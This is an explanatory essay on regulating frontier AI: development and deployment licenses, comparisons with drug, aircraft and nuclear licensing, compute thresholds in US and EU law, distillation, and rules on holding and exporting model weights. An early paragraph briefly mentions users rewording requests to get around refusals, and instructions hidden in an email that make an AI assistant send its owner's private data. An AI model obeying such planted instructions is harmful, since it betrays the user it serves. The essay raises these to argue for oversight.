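The argument starts from the fact that a new model's abilities are hard to predict. As developers add data and computing power, a model's overall error falls fairly smoothly, but particular skills, such as modular arithmetic and answering questions in Farsi, have sometimes appeared suddenly. Researchers dispute how real these jumps are. Even without them, nobody can test a general-purpose model on every task it might perform. It can also gain abilities after release, when a customer fine-tunes it, connects it to a search engine or asks it to reason step by step. A regulator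 that oversees banks and hospitals may therefore never learn of a customer who discovers a dangerous use.

Developers also cannot reliably control a model once people are using it. They train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding wordings that get around the refusals. An attacker can also hide instructions in an email that make an AI assistant reading it send him its owner's private data. Removing the skills behind harmful uses would often sacrifice too many useful ones, because a model that can write a company's newsletter, for example, can also write propaganda.

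Finally, models spread beyond the companies that develop them. The most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create in 2023, but using a finished one was far cheaper, so many more people could misuse a model than could build one. In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a language model whose weights it gave only to researchers who applied. Within a week, users had posted the weights on several websites. Rivals can also build similar models themselves. About seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, DeepMind had developed Gopher, which outperformed GPT-3 on many tests. But an open version of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, took two years to appear. Stanford researchers spent less than $600 on an imitation of ChatGPT, but later research suggested that their method did not match the larger model.

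These problems are worse in combination. A developer can't guard against an ability it doesn't know about, and by the time someone finds it, criminals or hostile governments may have copies of the model. Anderljung and colleagues conclude that regulation has to cover development, release and the period after release.

This argument supports testing before release more than it supports requiring permission before training. If the only danger came from customers, a regulator could let Larkfield train its model and step in when the company wanted to sell it. The case for a development license also depends on the premise that a model can do serious harm while it is still inside the company.

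### Two licenses for two stages

Anderljung and colleagues therefore treat the two licenses separately. The deployment license, the more familiar kind, would let a developer release a frontier model widely after showing that it met a set of safety standards, and only as long as it continued to comply. The paper compares this to drug regulation, where a company may sell a medicine only after proper testing.

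The development license is meant to cover what a deployment license would miss, including internal deployment and theft of the weights before release. Trials with hired testers also blur the line between development and deployment. A company may never release its model, and instead sell inventions produced with it. Overseeing development would also show regulators what was coming.

Anderljung and colleagues suggest fairly modest conditions for a development license. The developer might have to protect its models from theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before starting a new training run. Only the risk assessment requires predicting what the model will be able to do. Larkfield could show an inspector its locks, access rules and incident register before training any model.

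In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, Smith (2024), an analyst at the research organization RAND, adds a license for the hardware. In his example, Microsoft gets a license for the data center, and OpenAI gets one to train a model there and later applies for another to release it. He also describes a lighter version with a single license at release, which OpenAI would receive only if it had trained the model safely and securely. That would save two applications and still give the developer a reason to take care during training. But refusing the license at release would not help if someone had already stolen the model's weights.

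Anderljung and colleagues considered licensing justified only for the highest-risk activities, where there was evidence of potential large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate, and they did not ask for either license immediately. The models in use in 2023 did not yet appear to pose severe risks to public safety, so a license could have imposed a burden out of proportion to the danger. Regulators also lacked the tests they would need. Rules written too early might fix poor standards in law or hold up research, including research on making models safer. They wanted governments to start by developing standards and collecting information. Another option was a supervisory authority that could punish violations, but it would be less preventive than a license because it would act after the violation.

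### What drugs, aircraft and reactors suggest

Supporters of licensing often pointed to industries that already need permission. The American systems differ in what they license and when.

| Industry | What needs permission | When | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Selling a medicine | After trials, before sale | Laboratory and clinical studies, details of manufacture |
| Aircraft | A design, its production and each aircraft | Before normal service, with a special certificate for experimental flights | Engineering analysis, ground and flight tests |
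| Nuclear power | Building and operating a reactor | Before construction and before operation, or both at once | Safety analysis of the design and site |

Drug approval has the best figures on delay. Guha and colleagues report that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took a median of 2.8 years to review standard and priority applications between 1986 and 1992. By 2018, the median for standard applications was 10.1 months. Researchers who studied the change found that the agency may have saved time by relying on less evidence, so the faster reviews may have reduced safety somewhat.

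Even ten months is a long time in AI. Altman testified that OpenAI spent more than six months testing and improving GPT-4 before releasing it. If a ten-month review had followed, testing and review together would have taken more than twice as long as DeepMind needed to produce a stronger model than GPT-3. By the end of such a review, competitors might already have overtaken the model.

Guha and colleagues cite a study of 63 of the 355 drugs and biological products that the FDA approved between 2009 and 2018, which found that the median cost of bringing one to market was $985 million. This is an upper limit on the cost of licensing because it includes research and trials, and a careful company would run some trials even if they weren't required.

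Aircraft certification shows what a license can do and how it can fail. Boeing applied to certify the 737 MAX in 2012, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved it in March 2017. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. A House of Representatives committee investigated and faulted both Boeing's design and the FAA's oversight. Boeing employees had done much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf. But the FAA could still ground the aircraft, and it kept the 737 MAX out of service in the United States for 20 months. A regulator could likewise take a model on Larkfield's servers out of service, but not a model whose weights have been published.

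One aviation rule comes closer to a development license. Anderljung and colleagues note that an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate for test flights and must fly under restrictions, because research can endanger people too. Their other example is the Federal Select Agent Program, which requires most people who hold certain dangerous germs and toxins to register, follow handling rules and accept inspections. Both apply to something that already exists and is known to be hazardous, whereas a development license for AI would apply before anyone knew whether the model was dangerous.

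Nuclear licensing starts earliest, since a company needs permission before it builds, and it can take years. The operator of the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied for a license for two new reactors in March 2008 and received it in February 2012. The second reactor began commercial operation in April 2024. The wait for the license took about four of those sixteen years, though safety requirements also affect the time and cost of construction. A licensed reactor can still have an accident. The one that partly melted down at Three Mile Island in March 1979 had received its operating license the year before.

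Nuclear licensing seems the closest model for a development license in its timing, because approval comes before construction, but the evidence available to regulators is very different. Engineers can calculate from a reactor's design how it will behave if a pump fails. Larkfield cannot make a comparable calculation about its model before training. A regulator could still check the company's security before licensing the training, as nuclear regulators check guards and fences, but it could not certify the model itself.

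Anderljung and colleagues cite aviation and power generation but give no figures for what licensing has cost or prevented in those industries. Such figures are hard to produce because nobody can observe the accidents that would have happened without a license. The precedents show that governments can run licensing systems for dangerous technology over decades, but they provide much less evidence about whether an AI license would be worth its cost.

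### Could a regulator judge the applications?

Guha and colleagues made the most detailed case against licensing. They begin in 2010, when researchers created what they called a synthetic life form and newspapers predicted homemade plagues, which did not follow. In 2023, a widely reported exercise at MIT suggested that chatbots could help students with no scientific training cause a pandemic, but Guha and colleagues found much the same pointers on Wikipedia. If the information is already public, controls on laboratories and suppliers may do more good than licensing language models. Anderljung and colleagues also want companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders, but in addition to rules on models.

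The objection about tests is harder to answer. Safety tests work best when they imitate real use, as car crash tests imitate common accidents. It is unclear what a test of a general-purpose model should imitate. Such a model also changes after approval, so each time Larkfield updated its model, the regulator would have to decide whether the new version needed a new license.

The FDA already faces a narrower form of this problem. By October 2022 it had cleared more than 500 medical devices that use AI, the first of them in 1995, and it has explored giving manufacturers advance approval for certain updates. These clearances show that a government can license AI products at some scale. But a program that reads scans has one task and a known group of patients, and Guha and colleagues doubt that the FDA's procedures would suit frontier models.

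Smith accepts much of this. He says the science of AI evaluation is in its infancy, notes that leading developers still discover new abilities after release, and proposes more research and repeated tests during training, before release and afterwards. Repeated tests are better than a single examination, but officials would still need a standard for which results should lead to refusal. Until someone sets that standard, a deployment license would rest largely on the regulator's judgment. The objection is weaker against the security conditions of a development license, because inspectors know how to check who has access to a server.

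A second group of objections concerns the regulator. It would have to define standards, review applications and revoke licenses, but the government has trouble hiring and keeping technical staff. Its workload could also grow quickly as developers learned to get the same performance from smaller models. Foreign developers might ignore the system.

Smith thinks a government could find the expertise. The Department of Commerce already had duties under President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, and the Department of Energy has national laboratories with supercomputers and experience handling secrets. Contractors could help at first, but Smith thinks the agency would eventually need its own specialists. In *New rules?*, a study of British regulation of medicines, finance and carbon emissions, Smakman and Davies (2024) found that those systems developed over time in response to growing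 harm. This is a fair answer to the claim that government could never do the job, but also a reason not to give a new agency the power to stop training runs from the start.

### Would licensing protect the large companies?

The company that asked the Senate to require licenses was one of the few that could easily have afforded them. Guha and colleagues warn that licensing tends to favor established companies, which can spread the cost of compliance over a large business. Fewer competitors could mean higher prices and fewer outsiders examining models. Outside examination is how many security flaws in software are found. If the requirements were burdensome enough, licensing would act as a partial ban on everyone else.

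Anderljung and colleagues share the concern and suggest subsidies to help smaller developers comply. To prevent capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises, they would involve many interest groups in writing the rules, rely on independent experts, rotate officials between roles and make them wait before taking jobs in industry. Smakman and Davies add that regulators may do worse on safety if the law also requires them to promote innovation or growth. They recommend having other independent institutions that can hold the regulator to account.

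These safeguards do more to protect the regulator's independence than to reduce the harm from delays. A company able to spend $100 million on training could probably afford the paperwork, but waiting for approval is harder for a newcomer than for an established developer, which can keep selling its existing model while officials review the next one. A company whose only model is under review has nothing to sell, and a subsidy for compliance costs would not replace the missing revenue. A licensing system meant to keep the market open would therefore also need a firm deadline for decisions. However, a deadline puts pressure on the regulator to decide with less evidence, which may be what happened at the FDA.

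## Training compute as the threshold, from October 2023

Altman wanted the threshold for a license to depend on what a model can do, but a regulator cannot test a model that nobody has trained. A threshold based on computing power avoided this problem. Within ten days of the Senate hearing, OpenAI suggested a "capability (or resources like compute) threshold" as a starting point for governing far more powerful systems, and Microsoft wrote that a compute threshold might be "the best option on offer today". Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues trace how governments took up the idea in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, beginning with President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023.

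### Counting the operations

A developer can estimate training compute from two figures that it chooses before the run starts. One is N, the number of parameters, which are the adjustable numbers that make up the weights. The other is D, the number of tokens, or short pieces of text, that the model processes in training. The usual approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D.

For each token, making a prediction takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

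Take a model with 405 billion parameters trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which is the size of the largest version of Llama 3.1, released by Meta in 2024:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

That is almost four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 but well below 10^26, the usual threshold in American laws. The same model would have to be trained on about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10^26. In some newer designs, called mixtures of experts, each token passes through only part of the model, so N should include only the parameters used for each token.

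The other method calculates compute from the hardware, as in the calculation for Larkfield's run. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the speed of an Nvidia A100 chip as 312 trillion operations a second. At that speed, 10,000 of these chips would take 20 weeks to train the 405-billion-parameter model, and longer in practice because chips rarely run at full speed. A regulator can use the two methods to check whether the compute a developer declares is consistent with both the model and the hardware.

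Larkfield's planned run of about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP would be above the EU's threshold and below the American one. If the engineers extended it from 100 days to 116, it would be above both.

### The US order and the thresholds that followed

Biden's order set its general threshold at 10^26 operations. According to Heim and Koessler, a company developing or planning to develop a model above that threshold had to notify the government, report how it protected the weights, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The company did not need the government's permission to develop the model.

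For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the order set the threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23. This makes sense if a small specialized model could help someone design a pathogen. But the lawyers Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn point out in *Beyond FLOPs* that neither the American nor the EU authorities explained in any detail how they chose their thresholds. The order's drafters meant its thresholds to be temporary, pending consultation. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before any revision, but its general threshold reappeared in state laws.

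| Rule | Threshold in FLOP | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order of 2023, revoked in 2025 | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological data | Notification, reports on security and tests |
| EU AI Act, adopted in 2024 | 10^25 | A presumption of systemic risk |
| California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | 10^26 and a compute cost above $100 million | A safety plan and reasonable care |
| US Treasury rule on investment in Chinese AI, in effect since January 2025 | 10^25, or 10^24 for biological data | A ban on certain investments |
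| The same Treasury rule | 10^23 | Notification of certain investments |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026 | 10^26 | Safety and transparency duties |
| New York's RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025 | 10^26 and a compute cost above $100 million | Safety and reporting duties from January 2027 |

The only ban in the table applies to investors rather than developers, and it has one of the lower thresholds. California's 2026 law also has a revenue criterion, which adds duties for large companies.

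### The EU's presumption of systemic risk

The AI Act has a separate class for general-purpose models with systemic risk, which is roughly a risk of large-scale harm to society. Mondaq compares such a model to a powerful jet engine, which can be dangerous before anyone knows what it will propel. A model belongs in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. According to *Article 51* on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, the law presumes that a model has these capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP, unless its provider can show otherwise.

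If Larkfield wants to sell its new model in Europe, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or reasonably foreseeing that it will, according to AlgeriaTech's *Why 2 August 2026 Is the Real Enforcement Date*. Larkfield knows the size of the training run from its budget, so the duty could begin before training starts. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) for the Commission's research center, proposes that developers notify when they commit the resources for pretraining.

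Larkfield can then contest the presumption. According to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, the Commission's guidelines would require the company to demonstrate from the model's capabilities that the model does not present a systemic risk. Larkfield would have little such evidence before training. The threshold makes early notification possible, but any dispute over whether the model belongs in the class will usually have to wait until the model can be tested.

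The Commission can also put a model below 10^25 in the class, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. An annex to the Act lists criteria for this decision, and the European Commission says that a model's autonomy or its use of tools can be decisive. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 52*, a provider may ask for a reassessment after six months if it has objective, detailed and new reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait at least another six months before asking again. The Commission must publish a list of the models in the class, though it may protect trade secrets.

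A provider in this class must evaluate its model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and its physical infrastructure. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models before release, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Developers still don't need a license, but the Commission's power to take a model off the market gives them a strong reason to settle any doubts first.

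### The Commission has not changed the number

Article 51 requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission does this by a delegated act, which changes a detail of a law without a full round of new legislation. By late November 2026 it had not used this power, and the official text, including the amendments of July 2026, still set the threshold at 10^25.

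Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported revising the threshold and giving providers a way to rebut the classification. The Commission planned to brief member states on the matter in September 2025.

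An internal note of February 2026 made reviewing the threshold one of that year's priorities but set aside work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April the Commission had still not committed to an update, and Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that tens of models were likely to cross the threshold in the coming months.

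Delay is partly justified because developers plan training runs many months ahead, and a threshold that moves every year is harder to plan around. But the drafters gave the Commission the power to change the threshold because they expected it to become outdated, and the Commission has not yet done so despite three years of rapid progress.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler, who were at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, make a case for the threshold that does not depend on compute being a good measure of danger. More compute tends to lower a model's error. Lower error tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk, because people can misuse the model for worse purposes and will rely on it in more important settings. None of these relationships is exact, so they call training compute only "a very crude proxy for risk".

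The advantages of training compute as a threshold are mostly practical. A developer can easily calculate the compute used and, unlike a test score, can estimate it before training. With a given training method, a developer cannot reduce compute without making the model less capable. Outsiders can also verify the figure, because a company that rents out chips knows how much computing a customer used without seeing the customer's code or data.

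Compute is also a guide to cost. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips costs about $7 million for a run of 10^25 FLOP and about $70 million for one of 10^26. These figures assume cheap chips and leave out salaries and failed experiments, so a whole project costs much more. A threshold in this range therefore exempts nearly every university and small company without their having to apply.

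Heim and Koessler conclude that compute should serve as a first filter and that, because it is a crude measure, it should trigger only duties that are fairly cheap and easy to reverse. Above the threshold, Larkfield would notify the regulator, test its model and assess the risks. The results would determine which safeguards it needs. A few precautions, such as strong security during training, could apply from the start, as long as Larkfield could drop them if they proved unnecessary. By this reasoning, a regulator could require Larkfield to report a planned run because of its size, but size would be a poor reason to refuse permission to train.

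Other laws already work this way. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess their systemic risks. Having that many users is a good enough reason to examine a platform, though it doesn't prove that the platform does harm.

Heim and Koessler think most AI rules should not depend on compute. The Lyon firm's CV ranker can discriminate even if training it took little compute, and a small model can infringe copyright as easily as a large one.

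### Small models, specialized models and the California veto

Google had objected to compute thresholds while the EU was still negotiating the Act. In its October 2023 paper, *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*, Google accepts that larger models tend to be more capable, but only if the design, training method and data stay the same. In practice all three keep changing. The paper cites LLaMA and Mistral 7B as small models that performed surprisingly well. It also describes two hypothetical models trained with equal compute, which a threshold would treat alike even though only one has carefully checked data and thorough safety tests.

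The examples of small models are weaker than they look, because size alone doesn't determine training compute. By the formula, a model with half the parameters and twice the training text uses the same compute. The imagined pair is no problem for a filter either, since a filter is meant to make both developers do the tests. Google's point about changing methods is the serious one, because it means that 10^25 FLOP yields more capability each year.

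Google preferred performance tests, which it compared to crash tests for cars. But it conceded that such tests were not yet well established and that even a good measure of capability would not measure risk. It also opposed mandatory testing by outsiders and wanted the details settled through voluntary codes. Its criticism of compute is stronger than the alternative it offered. Google also had an obvious interest in the outcome, as one of the companies most likely to exceed any threshold.

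The computer scientist Sara Hooker made a related critique in 2024. Heim and Koessler summarize her as questioning whether training compute is a good proxy for risk and warning that thresholds may soon become obsolete. They reply that she misdescribes existing laws and gives too little attention to what a threshold is for. Their reply answers the objection about the proxy fairly well, because a filter does not need to be as accurate as a final decision. It does not answer the warning about obsolescence, and Heim and Koessler themselves want regulators to keep updating the threshold.

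California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 with a threshold of 10^26 operations, and the legislature later added a compute cost threshold of $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn report that he argued smaller, specialized models could be as dangerous as large ones, or more dangerous, and that a focus on large models therefore risked "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement in favor of the public good".

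If small models are just as dangerous, a legislature could regulate them too, or regulate uses instead of models. Newsom's argument supports either option better than it supports leaving large models unregulated. A year later he signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which has the same 10^26 threshold but focuses on transparency. Training compute had not become a better proxy for risk in the meantime. The difference between the two bills fits Heim and Koessler's principle that a crude threshold is easier to accept when less depends on it, although political circumstances had also changed.

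In *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, Frazier and Reddie (2025) argue that regulators should start from the setting in which people use a model. They compare careful drivers moving large pickup trucks through a narrow street at 10 miles an hour with inexperienced teenagers driving small Fiats at 90. The Fiats are more dangerous, although the trucks are more powerful. They therefore want regulators to examine whether a model's training data suits its intended use. For instance, a model trained on English-language records from North American hospitals may make mistakes in a rural African clinic.

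This works well for a medical program with one purpose, but less well for Larkfield's model, which has no single intended use and was trained on text about almost every subject. Frazier and Reddie allow for a combination, in which high training compute would trigger a closer look at the data and the planned uses. Compute would then again be a filter, which is close to what Heim and Koessler propose.

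### Reasoning at run time and distillation

When legislators chose these numbers, most gains in capability came from pretraining. Erben and colleagues report that the connection between pretraining compute and capability has since weakened. Inference compute, which improves the answers of models such as o1, does not count toward the threshold, so two models with the same training compute can differ greatly in what they can do when a user pays for longer reasoning.

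Developers can now also train a model by having it work on problems and learn from its own attempts. This uses a great deal of computing to generate text rather than to adjust parameters, as does having an older model write training text. The AI Act's preamble includes the computing used for synthetic data and fine-tuning in the training compute total.

Expert advice on which compute to count changed within about a year. In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining compute. Fine-tuning usually added little to the total, and the largest share they knew of for a general-purpose model was about 14 percent. Counting it would have meant remeasuring after every small change. They also observed that the research linking compute to performance covered only pretraining.

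Erben and colleagues, again including Heim, recommended the opposite default in 2025: counting all computing that directly contributes to adjusting the finished model's parameters, with specific exclusions. They add that they would probably have given different advice a year earlier. The broader count is harder to carry out, but a count of pretraining alone would miss half the run if a developer moved half of its training into a later stage.

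Even a complete count of compute would not show how much the later stages improve a model. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pretraining can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. On those figures, a model trained with between 5 × 10^23 and 2 × 10^24 FLOP could, with such improvements, perform like a model at the EU's threshold without them.

Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, makes the compute count even less informative. Suppose Larkfield uses its large model to produce 5 trillion tokens of text and trains a small model with 20 billion parameters on them. By the formula, that run takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a tenth of the EU's threshold, but the small model may have many of the large model's abilities. The total rises if Larkfield has to add the compute used to produce the text, but a rival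 who collected the text by questioning Larkfield's public chatbot might never know how much that was.

New York's legislators tried to address this in the RAISE Act, which, as signed, also covers models distilled from a model above its thresholds. California's 2026 law has no such provision. New York's approach suits the problem better, but it depends on proving where a model's training text came from. Rules for other modified models raise similar questions of origin.

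Developers could also stop a run just short of the threshold. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn worry that this would leave models undertrained and more prone to error. Developers would lose out by stopping far short, as Heim and Koessler argue, but a run of 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP produces almost the same model as one of 10^26. Any fixed threshold will exclude some models that are nearly identical to ones it includes. The EU partly addresses this by letting the Commission designate models below its threshold.

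### Cheaper training and a fixed number

Better methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn cite Griffin, a Google DeepMind design that performed about as well as comparable models after training on less than a sixth as many tokens. By the formula, cutting tokens sixfold also cuts compute sixfold if the number of parameters stays the same. Not every advance is this large, and a design that works at a small scale may help less at the frontier.

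Suppose the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of r each year. A capability that first took 10^26 FLOP will take 10^26 / r^t after t years. It reaches 10^25 when r^t = 10, so

t = ln 10 / ln r.

This takes 2.1 years if the compute needed falls threefold each year, and 1.3 years if it falls sixfold. The true rate is uncertain and depends on the capability, so the table includes two other rates for comparison. The last column shows how much compute the same capability would take after three years, the time between Biden's order and October 2026.

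| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until a 10^26 capability takes 10^25 | Compute needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.3 | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 3-fold | 2.1 | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 4-fold | 1.7 | 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 6-fold | 1.3 | 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP |

At any of the three faster rates, a developer could by now have trained a model as capable as the ones Biden's order was meant to cover without reaching even the EU's lower compute threshold. At the slowest rate, training that model would still take slightly more compute than the EU threshold.

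Chips are also getting cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of computing a dollar buys on AI chips doubles every 2.1 years. With efficiency also tripling each year, a training run that cost $70 million would cost about $3.5 million after 2.1 years. This drop in cost alone can cause a threshold chosen to exempt small companies to begin including them.

Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that pace, a developer moves from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP in about 20 months. If tens of models cross the EU's threshold in 2026, as Bertuzzi expects, a similar number could reach the American threshold in 2028, provided that growth continues at the same rate.

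A fixed threshold can therefore become too low, because it covers more and more models that are no longer near the frontier, and at the same time too high, because it misses small models with capabilities that seemed alarming when legislators set it. Whether to raise or lower it depends on its purpose. If 10^25 was the right number on a given day, a regulator who wants to catch the same capability three years later would have to lower it to 3.7 × 10^23, assuming a threefold yearly gain in efficiency. A regulator who wants to keep the same distance from the largest runs would have to raise it to 6.4 × 10^26, about 1,700 times the first regulator's threshold.

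Heim and Koessler give further reasons to raise the threshold, such as evidence that the models above it are fairly harmless, or a society that has learned to cope with attacks and failures. More criminals with the will and skill to use AI would be a reason to lower it. France and Germany's demand for a higher threshold makes sense if the systemic-risk class is for the most advanced models, but would be a mistake if the class is meant to contain every model above a fixed level of danger.

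### Updating, ranking, testing and combining

Regular updates are the simplest remedy, and several laws provide for them. California's Department of Technology has to assess by 1 January 2027 whether the state's definition of a frontier model is still accurate. But the EU's experience shows that an authority with the power to update a threshold may leave it unchanged for years. A fixed review date is stronger than a duty to act "when necessary", because a missed date is obvious.

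A law could set a relative threshold that adjusts itself, for example by covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. Erben and colleagues similarly suggest using compute thresholds to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because tracking a fixed level of capability becomes too difficult as methods improve. The number of covered models would stay manageable for an office with limited staff.

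The drawback is that a developer's duties would then depend on its rivals. Larkfield might not know how large a competitor's secret training run was, or whether its own model would still be covered when training ended. A regulator could solve this by announcing a number once a year, which would again be an update, but one based on a clear formula. A relative threshold would also release older models from their duties as soon as larger ones arrived, even if the older models could still help someone make a weapon.

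Capability tests come closest to measuring what worries legislators. They also reflect gains from distillation, better methods and longer reasoning, as long as testers give the model the tools and time that a determined user would. The problem with using them as a starting point, as with Altman's 2023 proposal, is that they come after training, and a regulator first has to decide which of thousands of models to test. Heim and Koessler discuss another measure, effective compute, which adjusts the raw compute count for better methods. It follows capability more closely but is much harder to measure, so a regulator and a developer could easily disagree about the result.

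Most recent proposals therefore combine several criteria. In October 2025, the Commission's research center published six studies, listed by AI Watch (2025), which cover capability tests as well as compute. One proposes a model's reach, or the number of people who use it, as a further sign of systemic risk, according to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*. Google had argued in 2023 that user numbers are a poor guide, since a few users in critical positions can do more damage than millions with trivial requests. User numbers are also unknown before release. Reach is still useful for a different kind of harm, such as an error that affects millions of people at once, and here a regulator can wait until the number of users is known.

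The way a law combines its criteria affects which models it covers. SB 1047 and the RAISE Act required a model to exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute costs. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, so the cost criterion sets the effective threshold. As chips get cheaper, $100 million buys more compute, and after 2.1 years the effective threshold would be about 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP. The cost criterion keeps small companies outside the law, but it also lets the most efficient developers train stronger models without being covered. The EU lets the Commission add a model because of its capabilities or impact, even if its training compute is low. This is a better safeguard against small but dangerous models, but only if the Commission finds out about them, because a developer below the threshold doesn't have to report its compute under this rule.

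## Rules on holding and releasing model weights, from 2024

A compute threshold applies once, to a training run, but the resulting weights can change hands for years. Suppose Larkfield reports its run to every regulator that asks, and a year later an employee steals the weights on a drive. The theft crosses no compute threshold, because the model's training compute hasn't changed, but it puts the model in the hands of someone Larkfield never vetted. Much the same can happen if Larkfield sends a copy abroad or publishes one. From 2024, governments began to consider rules triggered by what people do with the weights.

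### Holding, transferring, publishing and modifying

A company holds weights when it stores them, and the main danger is theft. It transfers them when it gives a copy to a known recipient, such as a data center in another country. It publishes them when it makes them available to anyone. Modifying weights changes what the model does, usually through fine-tuning. This doesn't always require having the files, since some developers let customers fine-tune a model through an interface.

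| Act | What a rule can require | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Holding | Secure storage and vetted staff | Yes, by deleting the files |
| Transferring | A license, or a recipient with secure storage | Only if the recipient cooperates |
| Publishing | Tests beforehand, or permission | No |
| Modifying | Tests of the new version, updated documents | Only for copies it still controls |

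A single rule for all four acts would work badly. Security standards make sense for a secret file but not for one that thousands of people have downloaded, and a ban on transfers could stop Larkfield from using its own servers in Ireland. Some American drafts of 2024 and 2025 focused on the first act and would have required a permit to possess the weights of powerful models, while the US government started with the third.

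### The American study of open weights

Biden's order of 2023 called for a study of open weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, published the result in July 2024 as NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). It used a marginal-risk test, which, as the law firm Akin (2024) explains, assesses the risks of open weights specifically and leaves aside the risks of AI in general. In symbols,

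marginal risk = R(published) − R(withheld).

R(withheld) includes everything people could do anyway with search engines, closed models and weights already in circulation. Suppose a type of cyberattack succeeds 5 percent of the time with those tools, and 6 percent of the time when attackers also have Larkfield's weights. The marginal risk of publishing the weights is then one percentage point.

This keeps a regulator from blaming open weights for dangers that would exist without them. But the answer depends on who publishes first. The first open model with a dangerous skill adds a lot of risk, and the second adds hardly any because the skill is already available. Ten releases that each add one percentage point to an attacker's success rate could also pass one by one, although together they would raise it from 5 to 15 percent.

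In its fact sheet, NTIA (2024) called for monitoring without mandatory restrictions on open model weights. It noted that open weights make AI tools available to small companies, researchers, nonprofits and individuals. According to the advocacy group Public Knowledge, NTIA found too little evidence to justify restrictions.

The monitoring had three stages. FedScoop reported that the government would first collect evidence through research and, "if appropriate", compulsory audits and disclosures that could extend to closed models. It would then evaluate the evidence. According to the Benton Institute's summary of the study, NTIA wanted to measure, among other things, how long abilities that first appear in leading closed models take to reach open ones. If the evaluation showed a need, the government could act, for instance by restricting access to models.

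That delay is worth measuring because it is the warning time a government has. If a closed model proves good at breaking into hospital networks, hospitals have until the first comparable open model is released to fix their systems. The last stage of the plan is weak because NTIA left the benchmarks that would justify action for later, and any restriction would apply only to models that nobody had published yet.

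### The export rule of January 2025

Six months later the Commerce Department regulated weights, but only closed ones. Its Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, added them to the list of goods that need an export license. The Bureau cited intelligence assessments that AI could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction and support cyberattacks and mass surveillance.

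The control covered closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. Officials would review license applications with a presumption of denial, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Companies based in the United States and certain allied countries had a broad exception. If Larkfield had extended its run to 116 days and crossed the threshold, it could still have moved the weights to its own data center in most of the world, provided the site met security standards. It would have needed a license to give them to a company from a country not on the list of allies. The rule also covered weights produced abroad with chips made using American technology, including versions fine-tuned later.

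The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) required data centers that wanted the Bureau's approval to keep controlled weights on machines that no other organization used, and to limit how fast data could leave through any connection to them. If a thief could copy the whole model through a connection within six months, the operator had to restrict that connection to a well-defined interface, such as one that only answers questions. Copying 800 gigabytes of weights in six months requires a speed of about 51 kilobytes a second. An ordinary home connection is much faster than that, so almost any useful connection would have needed a restricted interface.

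Approved data centers outside the allied countries could also fine-tune a controlled model with at most 25 percent of the operations used to train it. For a model at the threshold, that is 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, two and a half times the amount at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The limit was meant to stop companies from training new frontier models and calling it fine-tuning, and it allowed nearly all ordinary customization.

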